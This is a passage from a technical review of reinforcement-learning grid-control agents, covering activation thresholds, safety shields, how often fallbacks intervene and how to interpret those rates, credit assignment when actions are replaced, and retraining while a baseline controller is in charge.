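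Van der Sar and colleagues also ran each trained agent at the other thresholds, which helps separate the threshold's effect during training from its effect when the agent runs. Without an opponent, agents trained at 0.80 completed 13.0% of episodes when they ran at 0.80, but 60.6% when they ran at 0.99. The only change was how often they could act, so much of the benefit came from preventing bad actions. Training at 0.99 as well raised completion to 92.6%, probably because the agents gained all their experience in the states that mattered.

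Agents with the opposite mismatch, trained at a threshold of 0.99 and run at 0.80, completed only 2.4% of episodes. They survived 17.8% of the steps, less than the 20.9% survived by doing nothing. They were acting in states they had never seen in training.

All the agents trained for 100,000 decisions, which took more computing time at high thresholds because more calm steps passed between decisions. When the researchers gave every agent the same training time instead, the agents with the low threshold of 0.80 trained for longer but still performed worse.

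These agents did not simulate substation actions before taking them, so the threshold prevented some harmful actions that a shield would have blocked. A shielded agent might gain less from waiting, since the shield would reject many of the harmful early actions. The experiment did not test this.

The benefit also shrank when van der Sar and colleagues combined the threshold with their other improvements, such as returning to the reference topology. Without an opponent, the combined agent completed 94.0% of episodes at a threshold of 0.99 and 96.3% at 0.95, and the grid spent less time overloaded at 0.95. With an opponent, the agent still did better at 0.99, surviving 8.6% of steps compared with 7.7% at 0.95. They therefore recommend a threshold between 0.95 and 0.99.

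They did not test thresholds above 1, but expect them to hurt because lines may trip before the agent acts. For example, with a threshold of 1.05 on present loading, a line that stays at 1.03 never activates the agent, yet it trips after its ten minutes of tolerance run out. If the loading passes 1.05, the agent may have time for only one action.

### Why a larger grid may need an earlier start

Waiting until a line's loading reaches 0.99 works if one action is usually enough. That seems to be true on the 14-substation grid, where de Jong and colleagues' greedy agent rarely took two actions in a row. A larger grid may need changes at several substations, and Grid2Op allows only one substation change per step by default. If a line will trip three steps after reaching 0.99, an agent that needs four steps has to start earlier.

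*HUGO* (2024) gives its agent this extra time on a 118-substation grid. The agent has a list of target topologies, which are complete grid configurations that have proved robust. Reaching one often takes several actions, so the agent divides the loading into bands:

| Highest loading | What the agent tries |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Return to the reference topology |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | Do nothing |
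| 0.85 to 0.95 | Move towards a target topology |
| Above 0.95 | A single substation action from the learned agent, then a target topology if necessary |

Hassouna and colleagues re-ran this agent alongside an earlier one that has only the learned component, with a threshold of 0.95. After they corrected the way both agents wrote their actions, this agent had a mean score of 41.81 and the earlier one 39.40. This suggests that acting early can help on a larger grid if the agent has useful actions available. The lower threshold may not have caused the gain, however, because the target topologies were also new.

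The small-grid results are also limited because Van der Sar and colleagues tested only PPO, and some of their findings on other design choices changed with the training settings. They suggest repeating the experiments with a more balanced opponent. A test that every agent fails within a few days is a poor measure of whether early preparation would help against occasional faults.

### Switching back and forth

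A threshold can lead the agent and the rules to undo each other's actions. Suppose the city in the three-line network uses 204 MW, of which plant A produces 120 MW and plant B 84 MW. With line A–B closed, the loading on B–C is 0.96. This exceeds the agent's threshold of 0.95, so the agent opens A–B, and the loading falls to 0.84. A rule that closes open lines whenever the highest loading is below 0.95 then closes A–B. The loading returns to 0.96, and the agent opens the line again. Under Grid2Op's default cooldown of zero, the line could change state every five minutes even if demand stayed the same.

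One remedy, which engineers call hysteresis, is to set the threshold at which the rule may undo the agent's action below the one at which the agent starts. The gap must be wider than the drop in loading from the action. In this example the drop is 0.12, so a rule that closes the line below 0.90 would continue the cycle, while one that closes it only below 0.80 would stop it. *HUGO*'s gap between 0.80 and 0.95 would be wide enough here, but another action might reduce loading by more.

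Simulating the reversal first addresses this, because the simulation would predict a loading of 0.96 with A–B closed and the rule would leave the line open. Requiring a predicted loading below 0.80, as Hassouna and colleagues do for returns to the reference topology, also leaves room for demand to rise before the agent has to act again. Van der Sar and colleagues' trained agents, which also simulate each return, made only about two to four returns per episode of up to four weeks when there was no opponent.

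The 2022 winner applies a minimum waiting time between returns to the reference topology, which limits how often a cycle can repeat but does not remove its cause. Applying the wait to the rule is safer than applying it to the equipment, because a cooldown on line A–B would also prevent the agent from switching that line in an emergency, as in the earlier example of falling wind.

The agent itself may need a separate exit threshold. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) describes the usual design as two modes, "do nothing" and "reduce the highest loading", with a single loading threshold for moving between them in either direction. Moving rapidly between these modes doesn't in itself cause extra switching, because one of them does nothing, but it can stop the agent partway through a sequence of actions. If the first of two actions reduces the loading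 from 1.02 to 0.94, an agent with a threshold of 0.95 stops there, and the loading may soon rise again. With an exit threshold of 0.90, the agent would stay active and could take the second action. This resembles the reverse switching condition in Simplex, which also delays the return to the other controller.

Operators can also reduce switching by accepting some redispatch. Fuxjäger and colleagues gave their agent a setting between 0 (redispatch only) and 1 (topology actions only) and tested it on 246 simulated days with congestion. At 0.5, the agent made 43% fewer switching operations than at 1 and used about a fifth of the redispatch it used at 0. It also left less congestion than at either extreme.

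## How often fallbacks fire and what the count means

Activation thresholds limit how often the learned agent proposes an action, and the shield controls which proposals reach the grid. The intervention rate is the share of the agent's proposals that the shield replaces. This rate depends partly on what researchers count, what they divide by and how hard the test is, so it may not show how far operators could trust the agent on its own.

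### What to count and what to divide by

Most Grid2Op agents make no proposals while the lines are lightly loaded, so there are far fewer proposals than steps. Suppose two agents run the same week of 2,016 steps. One completes the week, and the shield replaces 12 of its 60 proposals. The other causes a blackout after 400 steps, and the shield replaces 9 of the 30 proposals it makes before then.

| Measure | Agent that completes the week | Agent that fails at step 400 |
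|---|---|---|
| Replacements per episode | 12 | 9 |
| Replacements as a share of steps | 0.6% | 2.25% |
| Replacements as a share of proposals | 20% | 30% |

The count per episode makes the failed agent look better, because its episode left less time for replacements. Dividing by steps corrects for this but brings in the activation threshold:

rate per step = share of steps on which the agent is active × rate per proposal

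Raising the threshold usually lowers the fallback rate per step, even if the agent's proposals are no better than before. Dogoulis and Cordy call the five-minute steps micro-steps and the moments when their agent decides macro-steps. The rate per macro-step is therefore the rate per proposal, and it can be many times the rate per micro-step.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a replacement. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests safety filters on standard control problems, counts an intervention only when the executed action differs from the proposed one by more than a small tolerance. If a grid shield has an absolute limit and the agent proposes doing nothing during an overload, the proposal fails the check and the shield substitutes doing nothing. A count of failed checks includes this case, even though the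 executed action is the one the agent proposed.

For agents that work through a ranked list, the share of activations that end in the fallback is more informative than the number of failed checks. The soft-label agent of Hassouna and colleagues might reject six candidates and execute the seventh, which counts as six failed checks but no fallbacks. If all 2,030 candidates fail, the agent does nothing, which counts as one fallback.

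Expert rules also need their own counts. The soft-label agent returns to the reference topology only when its network is inactive, so a reversion never overrides the network. Other rules fire when a line's waiting time ends or at a set time of day. Including these events in the veto count would mix the agent's mistakes with routine grid maintenance.

In some designs, the fallback rate is largely chosen in advance. In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, the designers choose what share of critical states the fallback should cover. If they choose 95%, the fallback will take over in about 95% of those states, whether or not the agent's actions there were bad.

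### Vetoes after a forced outage

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) reports veto counts for several Grid2Op agents. In the hierarchical design, a high-level policy trained by RL chooses a topology action, and a one-step shield with an absolute limit then accepts or vetoes it. The comparison agents are "flat", meaning a single network chooses the action directly.

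Malik trained the agents on the 14-substation grid and capped each test episode at 200 steps, or 16 hours and 40 minutes. In the hardest test, a line was out of service from the start. The table gives averages over 20 episodes. The last column is the number of vetoes divided by the steps survived. These agents make a proposal at every step, so this is also the veto rate per proposal.

| Agent | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Vetoes per episode | Vetoes as a share of steps |
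|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, no shield | 50 | 1.21 | None possible | None possible |
| Flat, with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 | 15% |
| Hierarchical, with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.1% |

At face value, the shield tripled the flat agent's survival time, and the hierarchical agent hardly needed it. The hierarchical agent averaged 0.25 vetoes per episode over 20 episodes, or five in 4,000 steps, and all five could have come from one bad episode. A version with a stricter filter had no vetoes and a peak loading of 0.83, but a difference of five vetoes is too small to rank the two versions.

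Malik also ran 30 episodes without forced outages. The flat agent survived an average of 164 steps without the shield and 188 with it. An agent labelled "Random Safe", which apparently chose actions at random with the shield on, survived only 102. If so, the shield alone could not keep the grid running for a day even without forced outages, which fits the earlier point that a one-step check can accept actions that lead to a dead end.

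The agents then ran on a larger competition grid without retraining.

| Agent | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Vetoes per episode | Vetoes as a share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, no shield | 200 | 0.88 | None possible | None possible |
| Shield only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 | 9.4% |
| Hierarchical, no shield | 200 | 0.98 | None possible | None possible |
| Hierarchical, with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 | 6.2% |

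Every agent reached the cap, so survival can't be used to compare the designs' safety. The shield lowered the hierarchical agent's peak loading from 0.98 to 0.87. But the flat agent, the simplest design, reached 0.88 with no shield, so the shielded agent did only slightly better despite 12.4 vetoes per episode. This weakens Malik's conclusion that flat RL is insufficient for grid control. Another table in the paper lists 10.0 vetoes for the full system on the same grid, with no explanation for the difference.

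### Weaknesses in the hierarchical study

At most, this shield is guaranteed to reject any action whose simulation shows an overload at the next step. It cannot prevent an outage or a rise in demand. Malik describes safety as a runtime invariant, a property that holds at every moment however badly the agent behaves, but the shielded flat agent's average peak loading of 1.14 contradicts this.

The description of the shield is also inconsistent. The limit on predicted loading is 1.0 in the main text and 0.98 in the appendix, so a proposal at 0.99 might or might not count as vetoed. The shield replaces a vetoed proposal with the safe action that differs from it in the fewest control changes, according to the main text, or with doing nothing, according to the appendix.

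These two replacement rules usually agree if, as the appendix states, the only actions are doing nothing and disconnecting one line. Suppose the agent proposes disconnecting line A–B. Doing nothing is one change away from that action and disconnecting a different line is two, so doing nothing is the nearest safe action whenever it passes the check. The rules disagree only when doing nothing would leave a line overloaded, and the choice of replacement matters most in those cases.

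The main text lists more actions than the appendix, including reconnection and redispatch. If the appendix is correct, the agent can't restore the line that the test took out, and its best policy may be to leave the grid alone nearly all the time. An agent following that policy would trigger few vetoes on a healthy grid without having learned much about congestion. Comparison with a do-nothing agent would have tested this explanation, but Malik did not include one. In tests by van der Sar and colleagues, a passive agent on the same grid lasted about six days without an opponent and 13 hours under repeated attacks. Surviving for under 17 hours after a single outage may therefore take little skill, and the flat agent may have failed early because it disconnected lines needlessly.

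The transfer to the larger grid is hard to interpret too. Malik's network has one output per action, so it needs 21 outputs for the small grid's 20 lines and 60 for the large grid's 59. It is unclear how the same network could run on both without retraining. The paper also describes the larger grid as having 118 buses, but connecting 118 buses takes at least 117 lines.

The preprint doesn't report how much its results vary across episodes, and it still contains a note to replace two placeholder figures with the real charts. A shield plausibly helps a weak agent after an outage, and a weak agent plausibly triggers the shield more often. The rates of 15% and 0.1% are too uncertain to use as estimates for other systems.

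### How often expert rules fire

Van der Sar and colleagues counted how often three expert rules fired while their agents trained on the 14-substation grid. The table shows these counts as shares of steps, assuming that trained agents survived about 7,000 steps without an opponent and 460 with one, as they did in validation.

| Rule | Opponent | Times per episode | Approximate share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
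| Reconnect a line | Yes | 3–4 | 0.6–0.9% |
| Disconnect an overloaded line | Yes | 0.01 | 0.002% |
| Reconnect or disconnect a line | No | Below 0.005 | Below 0.0001% |
| Return to the reference topology | No | 2–4 | 0.03–0.06% |
| Return to the reference topology | Yes | 0.2–0.4 | 0.04–0.09% |

Counting reversions per episode can be misleading. Agents seem to revert about a tenth as often per episode when they face an opponent, but those episodes are about a fifteenth as long, so they revert at least as often per step.

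The reconnection count mainly reflects how often the opponent disconnects lines. Reconnections occur in 0.6–0.9% of steps and Malik's vetoes in 0.1%. Comparing these rates doesn't show which agent is better, because a reconnection does not correct the agent.

A rule that rarely fires can still matter, because one well-timed reversion can change the grid's configuration for days. Van der Sar and colleagues think the rule barely changed their training curves because reversions were rare. But in validation without an opponent, agents that reverted only three or four times in four weeks completed about nine percentage points more episodes than agents without the rule.

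### Rates from under 1% to 100% in one study

*Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) reports a wider range of veto rates for a different task. Its controller keeps the grid's frequency at 60 hertz by adjusting generators so that generation matches demand from moment to moment. Every 0.1 seconds, a neural network proposes new outputs for 48 generators on a model of the grid in north-eastern North America.

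Each proposed action goes through two checks. One estimates the new line flows with a linear approximation. The other predicts the frequency over the next second, using a simplified model that treats all the generators as one machine. If either check fails, a controller of the kind grids already use takes over for that step.

The headline intervention rate is 0.78%, from 22 test episodes of 40 seconds each. The rates in other conditions are very different.

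| Condition | Intervention rate |
|---|---|
| Selected network | 0.78% |
| Earlier design that proposed total outputs instead of changes in output | 100% |
| Networks retrained on 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the data | 0%, 8.0%, 16.4%, 2.0% and 14.0% |
| Separately trained network, with control steps from 0.05 to 1 second | 95–100% |
| Original grid inertia, or 15% less | 99.9% |
| 30% less inertia | 1.6% |
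| 50% less inertia | 11.5% |

Inertia is the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency, and wind and solar plants usually contribute little of it. The selected network was trained on a grid with 30% less inertia than the original. Shamseldein attributes the 99.9% rates to this mismatch. But the training data covered inertia values from 3 to 8 seconds, including the original 5.2, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

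Retraining on the full data gave a rate about 18 times the headline figure of 0.78%. Shamseldein attributes the uneven results across the retrained networks to chance in training. The headline figure therefore describes one selected network, and a designer who repeated the training could get a much higher rate.

The frequency stayed close to 60 hertz in all these tests, even when the fallback was almost always in control. The simulator forces generation and demand to balance at every step, which holds the frequency steady under any controller. Shamseldein acknowledges this effect when comparing controllers, but also takes the steady frequency as evidence that the fallback works. The forced balance weakens this evidence for the shield, because a harmful action that got through might not cause a visible failure in this simulator.

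The rates also leave out some of the hardest cases. Shamseldein tested the loss of 20 lines and 20 generators, and reports interventions on 0.8–1.0% of steps in the cases that the power-flow solver could solve. It solved all 20 generator outages but only one of the 20 line outages, so the rate is almost no guide to how often interventions happen after line outages. In the other 19, the calculation ended in voltage collapse, which Shamseldein regards as a known problem with this grid model.

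The frequency check also treats all generators as one machine, so it cannot detect groups of generators in different regions swinging against each other. On the low-inertia grid, the conventional controller raised the damping ratio of the main swing from 0.014 to 0.032. The same linear analysis found no extra damping from the neural network, although Shamseldein notes that the method cannot fully represent the network. Each accepted proposal replaces the conventional controller, which is known to damp these swings, so a low intervention rate might come with a less stable grid.

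### Telling a good agent from a weak check

A low rate can mean that the agent rarely proposes anything dangerous, that the test rarely puts it in danger, or that the check fails to recognise danger. *TwinGridShield* (2026), which tests a guard for grid actions proposed by language models, defines two error rates that help separate these cases:

- conditional unsafe acceptance (m) is the share of unsafe actions that the guard allows
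- conditional false block (f) is the share of safe actions that it rejects

If p is the share of proposals that are unsafe, the intervention rate is

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Very different systems can have the same rate. The table gives three invented examples, each with 10,000 proposals and 200 interventions.

| System | Unsafe proposals rejected | Unsafe proposals accepted | Safe proposals rejected | Intervention rate |
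|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, accurate check | 190 | 10 | 10 | 2% |
| Poor agent, check that misses most danger | 190 | 1,810 | 10 | 2% |
| Good agent, overcautious check | 10 | 0 | 190 | 2% |

The overcautious check rejects only 1.9% of safe proposals, but 95% of its interventions are mistakes because nearly all the proposals are safe.

Measuring these errors requires a more accurate safety check than the shield's own. In its main test, *TwinGridShield* labels actions with the same simplified power-flow model that the guard uses, so an error in the model would affect both the labels and the guard and go unnoticed. For a one-step shield, a tester could check each action with a full AC power flow, using the generation and demand that actually followed, and continue the simulation for several hours. The longer simulation matters in cases like the earlier falling-wind example, where a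 one-step test would have counted the shield's acceptance as correct.

In calculating error rates, *TwinGridShield* leaves out states that were unsafe before the action, because no verdict on the action could have changed that. This measures the guard's judgement more cleanly, but a grid operator would also want separate results for overloads. In those states, every action may leave some line over its limit, so "unsafe" could mean worse than the best available alternative.

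Error rates cannot show whether the test was easy. An agent that never meets a heavily loaded line will propose few unsafe actions, and even a crude check will handle those correctly. Running a do-nothing agent and the unshielded agent on the same episodes would show whether the test was easy. In Malik's larger-grid test, the unshielded agents also survived to the cap, so the shield had no failures to prevent. After their microgrid controller ran without any switches, Damare and colleagues searched for disturbances that would force a switch.

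Designers can also train an agent to keep the count low. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025), a small penalty for each intervention cut the average number of interventions from 170 to about 1 on one control task. On a simulated quadrotor, a penalty of the same size only cut it from 200 to 162. A lower count after such training is good if the agent has learned to avoid danger, but the agent may instead have learned to choose unsafe actions that the check misses. The only way to tell is to look for unsafe actions among those the check accepted.

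A high fallback rate does not guarantee safety either. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) tests a filter meant to keep small drones apart when satellite positioning is unreliable. At its most cautious setting, the filter overrode every action chosen by the drones' learned policy when the signal was only slightly degraded. Near-collisions were no less common than in normal operation, even though an action that satisfied the filter was almost always available.

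### What happens after each replacement

The value of a veto depends on what the fallback does next. *OperAItor* (2026), a study of agents that run simulated chemical plants, compares several ways to handle rejected proposals. Some send no new command after repeated rejections. Another, which uses a simulation of the plant, can apply a partial remedy if that is better than doing nothing. Two systems could therefore reject the same share of proposals but leave the plant in very different conditions. The study reports these differences instead of comparing the methods by acceptance rate alone.

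Researchers can measure the effect of a veto directly in a grid simulator by copying the environment each time one occurs. One copy executes the agent's proposal and the other executes the fallback, under the same demand, weather and outages. Comparing the copies after one step shows the immediate effect on line loading, and comparing them after several hours shows whether the fallback prevented or caused a blackout. Both copies should use the same controller and shield after the first action to isolate the effect of a single veto.

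This comparison would expose harmful vetoes like the one in the earlier overloaded-line example, where the loading rose to 1.12 instead of falling to 1.03. An intervention count includes that veto as a success, although it left the grid worse off. Studies of grid agents could report the share of vetoes that helped, made no difference or did harm, separately for healthy and overloaded grids. Operators of a real grid cannot run both branches, so they would have to estimate the rejected action's outcome with a simulator.

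## Training an agent whose actions are replaced

When a shield replaces an action during training, the reward comes from an action the agent did not choose. RL uses rewards to make an agent more or less likely to repeat an action, so the designer has to decide which action to assign the reward to. That decision affects what the agent proposes later and how it would behave without the shield.

### One replaced action, recorded three ways

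An RL program stores its experience as transitions, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Suppose the three-line network is in its starting state, where line B–C has a loading of 1.10. The agent proposes opening line A–C. The shield simulates this action, predicts a loading of 2.40, and opens A–B instead, which reduces the highest loading to 0.90. If the reward is 1 minus the highest loading, the reward for this step is 0.10.

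Suppose also that the agent keeps an estimate of each action's reward and proposes the action with the highest estimate. It starts with a mistaken estimate of 0.20 for opening A–C and an estimate of 0 for opening A–B. After each transition, it moves the estimate for the recorded action halfway towards the reward received. For simplicity, it ignores later rewards.

| What the record stores | New estimate for opening A–C | New estimate for opening A–B | Next proposal |
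|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action, with reward 0.10 | 0.15 | 0 | Open A–C |
| Executed action, with reward 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | Open A–C |
| Both actions, each with reward 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Open A–C |
| Both actions, with a penalty of −1 for the proposed one | −0.40 | 0.05 | Open A–B |

If the record stores only the proposed action, the estimate for opening A–C settles at 0.10 after many repetitions. This is correct while the shield replaces opening A–C with opening A–B, but badly wrong without the shield, because opening A–C would cut off the city. The agent also never learns that opening A–B earned the reward.

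Storing only the executed action gives the agent accurate information about the grid, but the agent never corrects its mistaken estimate of 0.20 for opening A–C, because the shield always blocks that action. The estimate for A–B rises only to 0.10, so the agent proposes opening A–C every time. A neural network might correct the mistake, because updating its estimate for one action also changes its estimates for others, but those changes could raise or lower the estimate for A–C.

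Storing both actions with the same reward brings both estimates to 0.10, so the agent does not learn to prefer the safe one and changes its proposal only when the penalty is applied.

The learning algorithm also limits the choice of which action to record. PPO is an on-policy method, meaning it learns from actions its current policy selected. Its update compares an action's probability under the new policy with its probability under the policy that selected it. An action the shield selected does not fit this calculation, so with PPO it is simplest to record the proposed action and the reward that followed. Off-policy methods, such as Q-learning, can also learn from actions another controller chose.

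### A shield before or after the choice

The credit problem arises only if the shield acts after the agent chooses. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places for a shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, which is a form of masking. The agent's choice is then always executed, so the record is never ambiguous. A post-posed shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe.

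*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a preemptive shield with a version of PPO that accepts masks. The software calculates the shield once, before training, from a model of a small game world. In a game where an adversary chases the agent, the shield, according to the paper, lets the agent focus on its task instead of learning how to escape by trial and error. Like other masks, this kind of shield would usually be too slow for a large grid.

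A post-posed shield avoids that drawback and works with an agent that is already trained. For training, Alshiekh and colleagues suggest two ways to treat a replaced proposal. Both credit the executed action with the reward it earned. One also penalizes the proposed action, and the other gives it the same reward as the executed action (see the last two rows of the table). Neither guarantees that the trained agent will stop proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

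The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. This produces more training data from each step. If the agent lists three actions and all are unsafe, the shield picks a fourth, and the agent can update its estimates for all four. The soft-label agent uses the same kind of loop but learns by imitation instead of from these updates.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested these options on a robot that had to visit two regions of a small maze while avoiding a moving opponent. The robot's agent found the best route only when it ranked three actions, instead of proposing one, and received no penalties for corrected actions. In a simulated car, an agent with a shield and no penalties learned faster than an unshielded agent and never crashed, while the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training. In the video game Seaquest, the shield prevented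 violations of two safety rules without changing the agent's performance.

These shields look further ahead than a one-step grid check. One of them controls the inlet valve of a 100-litre water tank. The valve must keep each new setting for three seconds, and up to two litres can flow in each second. The shield therefore blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, even though the tank would not overflow in the next second. A one-step grid check would miss a similar danger from a line in cooldown. An agent training with such a check may still cause blackouts, so the results for safe training do not directly apply to grids.

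### What is proved about learning

Alshiekh and colleagues show that a learning algorithm can still converge, or settle on a best policy, when a shield is added. They combine the shield and the environment into a single decision problem. When the shield changes "open A–C" to "open A–B", the agent sees the change as part of how the environment responds to its proposal. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type therefore converges on the combined one.

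The argument has two conditions that matter for grid control:

- The agent must observe the shield's internal state as well as the environment's, unless the shield's decision depends only on what the agent already observes.
- If none of the agent's ranked actions is safe, the shield must choose the replacement by a fixed rule or with fixed probabilities. These can depend on the state and on the agent's ranking but must not change over time.

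A shield that simulates one step and falls back to doing nothing can meet both conditions if the agent sees the same forecast as the shield. A shield with a stored backup plan meets the first condition only if the agent can see the plan. A fallback controller that engineers keep improving during training does not meet the second condition.

The result only preserves a guarantee that the algorithm already has, and PPO with a neural network generally has none. It also concerns the best policy for the shielded system, and that policy may propose actions that would be disastrous without the shield. In the three-line network, an agent that always proposes opening A–C could count as optimal, because the shield always replaces this proposal with the right action.

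### When decisions are hours apart

The activation threshold also complicates training, because an agent may make two decisions five minutes apart and the next one the following day. The time between decisions depends on demand, the weather and how well the last action worked.

RL usually assumes that one step separates each decision from the next. It updates the value of a state, meaning the total discounted reward the agent expects from there, towards the target

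r + γV(s′)

where r is the reward for the step, V(s′) is the value of the next state and γ is the discount factor. If k steps pass before the next decision, the target becomes

R + γᵏV(s′)

where R is the discounted sum of the k rewards, as in Dogoulis and Cordy's method, and s′ is the state at the next decision. The later value is now discounted k times instead of once. Van der Sar and colleagues modified a standard PPO program to handle varying gaps of this kind.

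Suppose each step survived earns a reward of 1, γ is 0.99, and the next decision state has a value of 50. If an action leads to another decision after one five-minute step, its target is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5. If an action keeps the grid calm for three hours, or 36 steps, its discounted rewards add up to 30.4. The value of the next decision state is discounted to 0.99³⁶ × 50 = 34.8, so the target is 65.2.

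A program that ignored the gap and counted only the first reward would give both actions a target of 50.5, so the agent could not learn that the second was better. A program that added up the 36 rewards but discounted the later value only once would overvalue the second action, giving it a target of 79.9.

Expert rules can also act during the gap. If a rule returns the grid to its reference topology an hour after the agent acts, the benefits count towards the agent's action. The agent may learn that a complicated rearrangement does no lasting harm, since the rule will undo it.

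### Adding a rule after training

A designer can train an agent without a shield and add one after training. Blackouts in a simulator cause no harm, and an unshielded agent experiences the consequences of its own mistakes. De Jong and colleagues added their Verify check to a trained network, and it prevented many failures. However, the fallback leads the grid into different states than the agent's own actions would, so the agent may face states that it never met in training.

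Few grid studies compare the two approaches directly. Malik trained a policy on reward alone and presents the shield as a run-time check, but does not make clear whether it was also on during training. Malik credits shielding with making learning more stable, which could be true only if the shield was on during training. Malik also describes the frequency of interventions as an implicit regulariser, meaning something that discourages bad solutions during learning. This too would require the shield to be on during training, because the number of interventions is not part of the reward.

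Van der Sar and colleagues provide better evidence from tests that switched expert rules on and off separately for training and for the final runs. The table gives averages over five training runs on the 14-substation grid. For the reversion agents, which trained and ran without an opponent, it shows the share of episodes completed. For the reconnection agents, which trained and ran with an opponent, it shows the share of steps survived.

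| Rule | Never used | Added after training | Used throughout | Removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to reference below 0.90 | 78.6% | 78.4% | 87.8% | 34.0% |
| Reconnect lines | 3.75% | 5.48% | 5.74% | 2.54% |

Adding reconnection after training gave nearly the full benefit. A restored line gives power another route whatever the agent has learned, so the agent hardly needs to adapt to the rule. Adding reversion after training gave no benefit, possibly because the agents had already learned to manage the grid from the configurations their own actions produced, so returning the grid to its starting configuration didn't help them.

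### Why removing the rule did so much harm

The last column of the table shows how agents performed without the reversion rule they had trained with. They completed 34.0% of episodes, compared with 78.6% for agents that had never had the rule. Both groups were tested under identical conditions, so the difference must come from what they learned in training.

This suggests that the agents had learned to rely on the rule. During training, the rule reset the grid in calm periods, so the agents had little need to undo their own changes or to choose actions that would still work several changes later. Without the rule, their changes stayed in place and they had to handle the results.

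Two other results support this explanation. Agents trained with reversion at a threshold of 0.80, where it fired less often, completed 54.4% of episodes when tested without it, compared with 34.0% and 38.2% for agents trained at 0.90 and 0.95. Agents trained with the reconnection rule survived 2.54% of steps without it, compared with 3.75% for agents that never had it.

However, the agents may not have learned anything specific about the rule. Any change that leads an agent into unfamiliar states can make it perform worse, as happened to the agents that trained at a high activation threshold and ran at a low one. Training with reversion probably gave the agents less experience of heavily rearranged grids, because every agent trained for the same 100,000 decisions and those with the rule would have made more of them near the reference topology. The practical consequence is the same as if the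 agents relied on the rule, but the remedy might be simpler, since a designer could keep the rule and start some training episodes from rearranged grids.

The available measurements do not settle the matter. Agents trained with the rule used an average of 18.2 different substation actions after it was removed, compared with 27.8 for agents that never had it. They may have learned a narrower range of responses, but their episodes were also shorter, which left less time to use different actions. The largest number of substations away from their reference configuration was about five in both groups. An average over time would better show whether changes had built up.

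A gap of 44.6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only five training runs per group. But the effect was not universal. Among agents that trained against an opponent and then ran without one, those trained with reversion at 0.95 completed 59.6% of episodes once reversion was removed, while those trained without reversion completed 35.4%. Reversion may have helped them learn under attack, although the same rule at 0.80 or 0.90 did not produce this benefit.

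The experiment is also only indirect evidence about shields, because reversion never overrides a proposal. An agent could similarly come to rely on a shield that replaces its bad proposals, especially if the fallback's reward is recorded as the reward for those proposals. Testing this would require turning off a shield that had been on throughout training.

### Penalties for triggering the fallback

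A designer can discourage reliance by making the agent pay for each replacement. In the microgrid study, Damare and colleagues gave their neural network one of three rewards at each step:

- −1000 if its action would trigger the switch to the baseline controller
- +100 if the voltage was within the tolerance around its target
- −100 × (voltage − target)² otherwise

With voltages in kilovolts, as elsewhere in the study, the third reward is never below about −0.02 while the voltage stays within its safety limits. It guides the network towards the target but is tiny compared with the other two. The penalty for a single trigger cancels the reward from ten steps on target, which discourages risky actions but doesn't rule them out. If a risky action could bring the voltage to its target 20 steps sooner, it might still increase the total reward. That is unlikely here, because the slower baseline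 controller would take over after the trigger.

How well such a penalty works depends on the check that triggers it. In the earlier overload example, a shield with an absolute limit rejects both the helpful action and doing nothing. If every rejection carries the same penalty, the agent gets no credit for finding the better action and may learn to avoid useful ones. A relative test would avoid this by penalising the agent only when its proposal is worse than doing nothing.

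### Retraining while the baseline is in charge

Damare and colleagues also kept training their network after it went into operation. Whenever its proposal triggered a switch to the baseline controller, the system stored that proposal with the penalty of −1000. They tried two ways of collecting further training data at every step until control returned to the network.

In off-policy retraining, the system records the trusted baseline controller's actions and the rewards based on the observed voltage, and the network learns from these records. In shadow-mode retraining, the network keeps proposing actions that the system does not execute. The system simulates the next state after each proposed action and calculates a reward from that state. The network therefore gets feedback on its own choices, but the feedback is only as accurate as the simulation.

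Both methods add the new transitions to the original training data, which the new transitions gradually replace. Damare and colleagues found that this made the policy change more steadily and let retraining begin before a large new sample had been collected. They prefer off-policy retraining because it brought similar benefits to the other method and needs no model of the microgrid.

They tested it on the small disturbances they had found that made the network output a dangerous action, running the network from each one in turn and retraining it whenever the baseline took over. The baseline was in control for only 40 to 128 steps in total, or 0.13 to 0.41 seconds, depending on the equipment and on how soon the baseline returned control. The retrained networks still failed in some cases with the earliest return, but handled every case with the two later settings, which gave more time for retraining.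 With only the solar panels connected, the average settling time in ordinary runs also fell from 67.5 to 60.4 milliseconds.

The retrained networks passed when tested on the same cases that had supplied their new training data. This shows that retraining can correct known mistakes, but showing that the networks had become safer in general would require a new search for disturbances.

Retraining would be slower on a transmission grid, where 128 steps of fallback control would take more than ten hours at one decision every five minutes. But shadow mode would need less extra computation than in the microgrid, because the shield already simulates each proposal and could pass the predicted loading to the training program. Any error in that simulation would then affect both which proposals the shield accepts and what the agent learns.

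## Simulator error and use on real grids

Every shield relies on a prediction. If the simulation predicts a line loading of 0.96 and the line actually reaches 1.02, the shield has approved an overload. If the simulation overestimates the loading, the shield can block an action that would have helped. These errors are small on a benchmark, where the simulator and the grid are nearly the same program. Prediction is harder in a control room, where operators must estimate the state of the real grid before they can simulate anything.

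### What can make the prediction wrong

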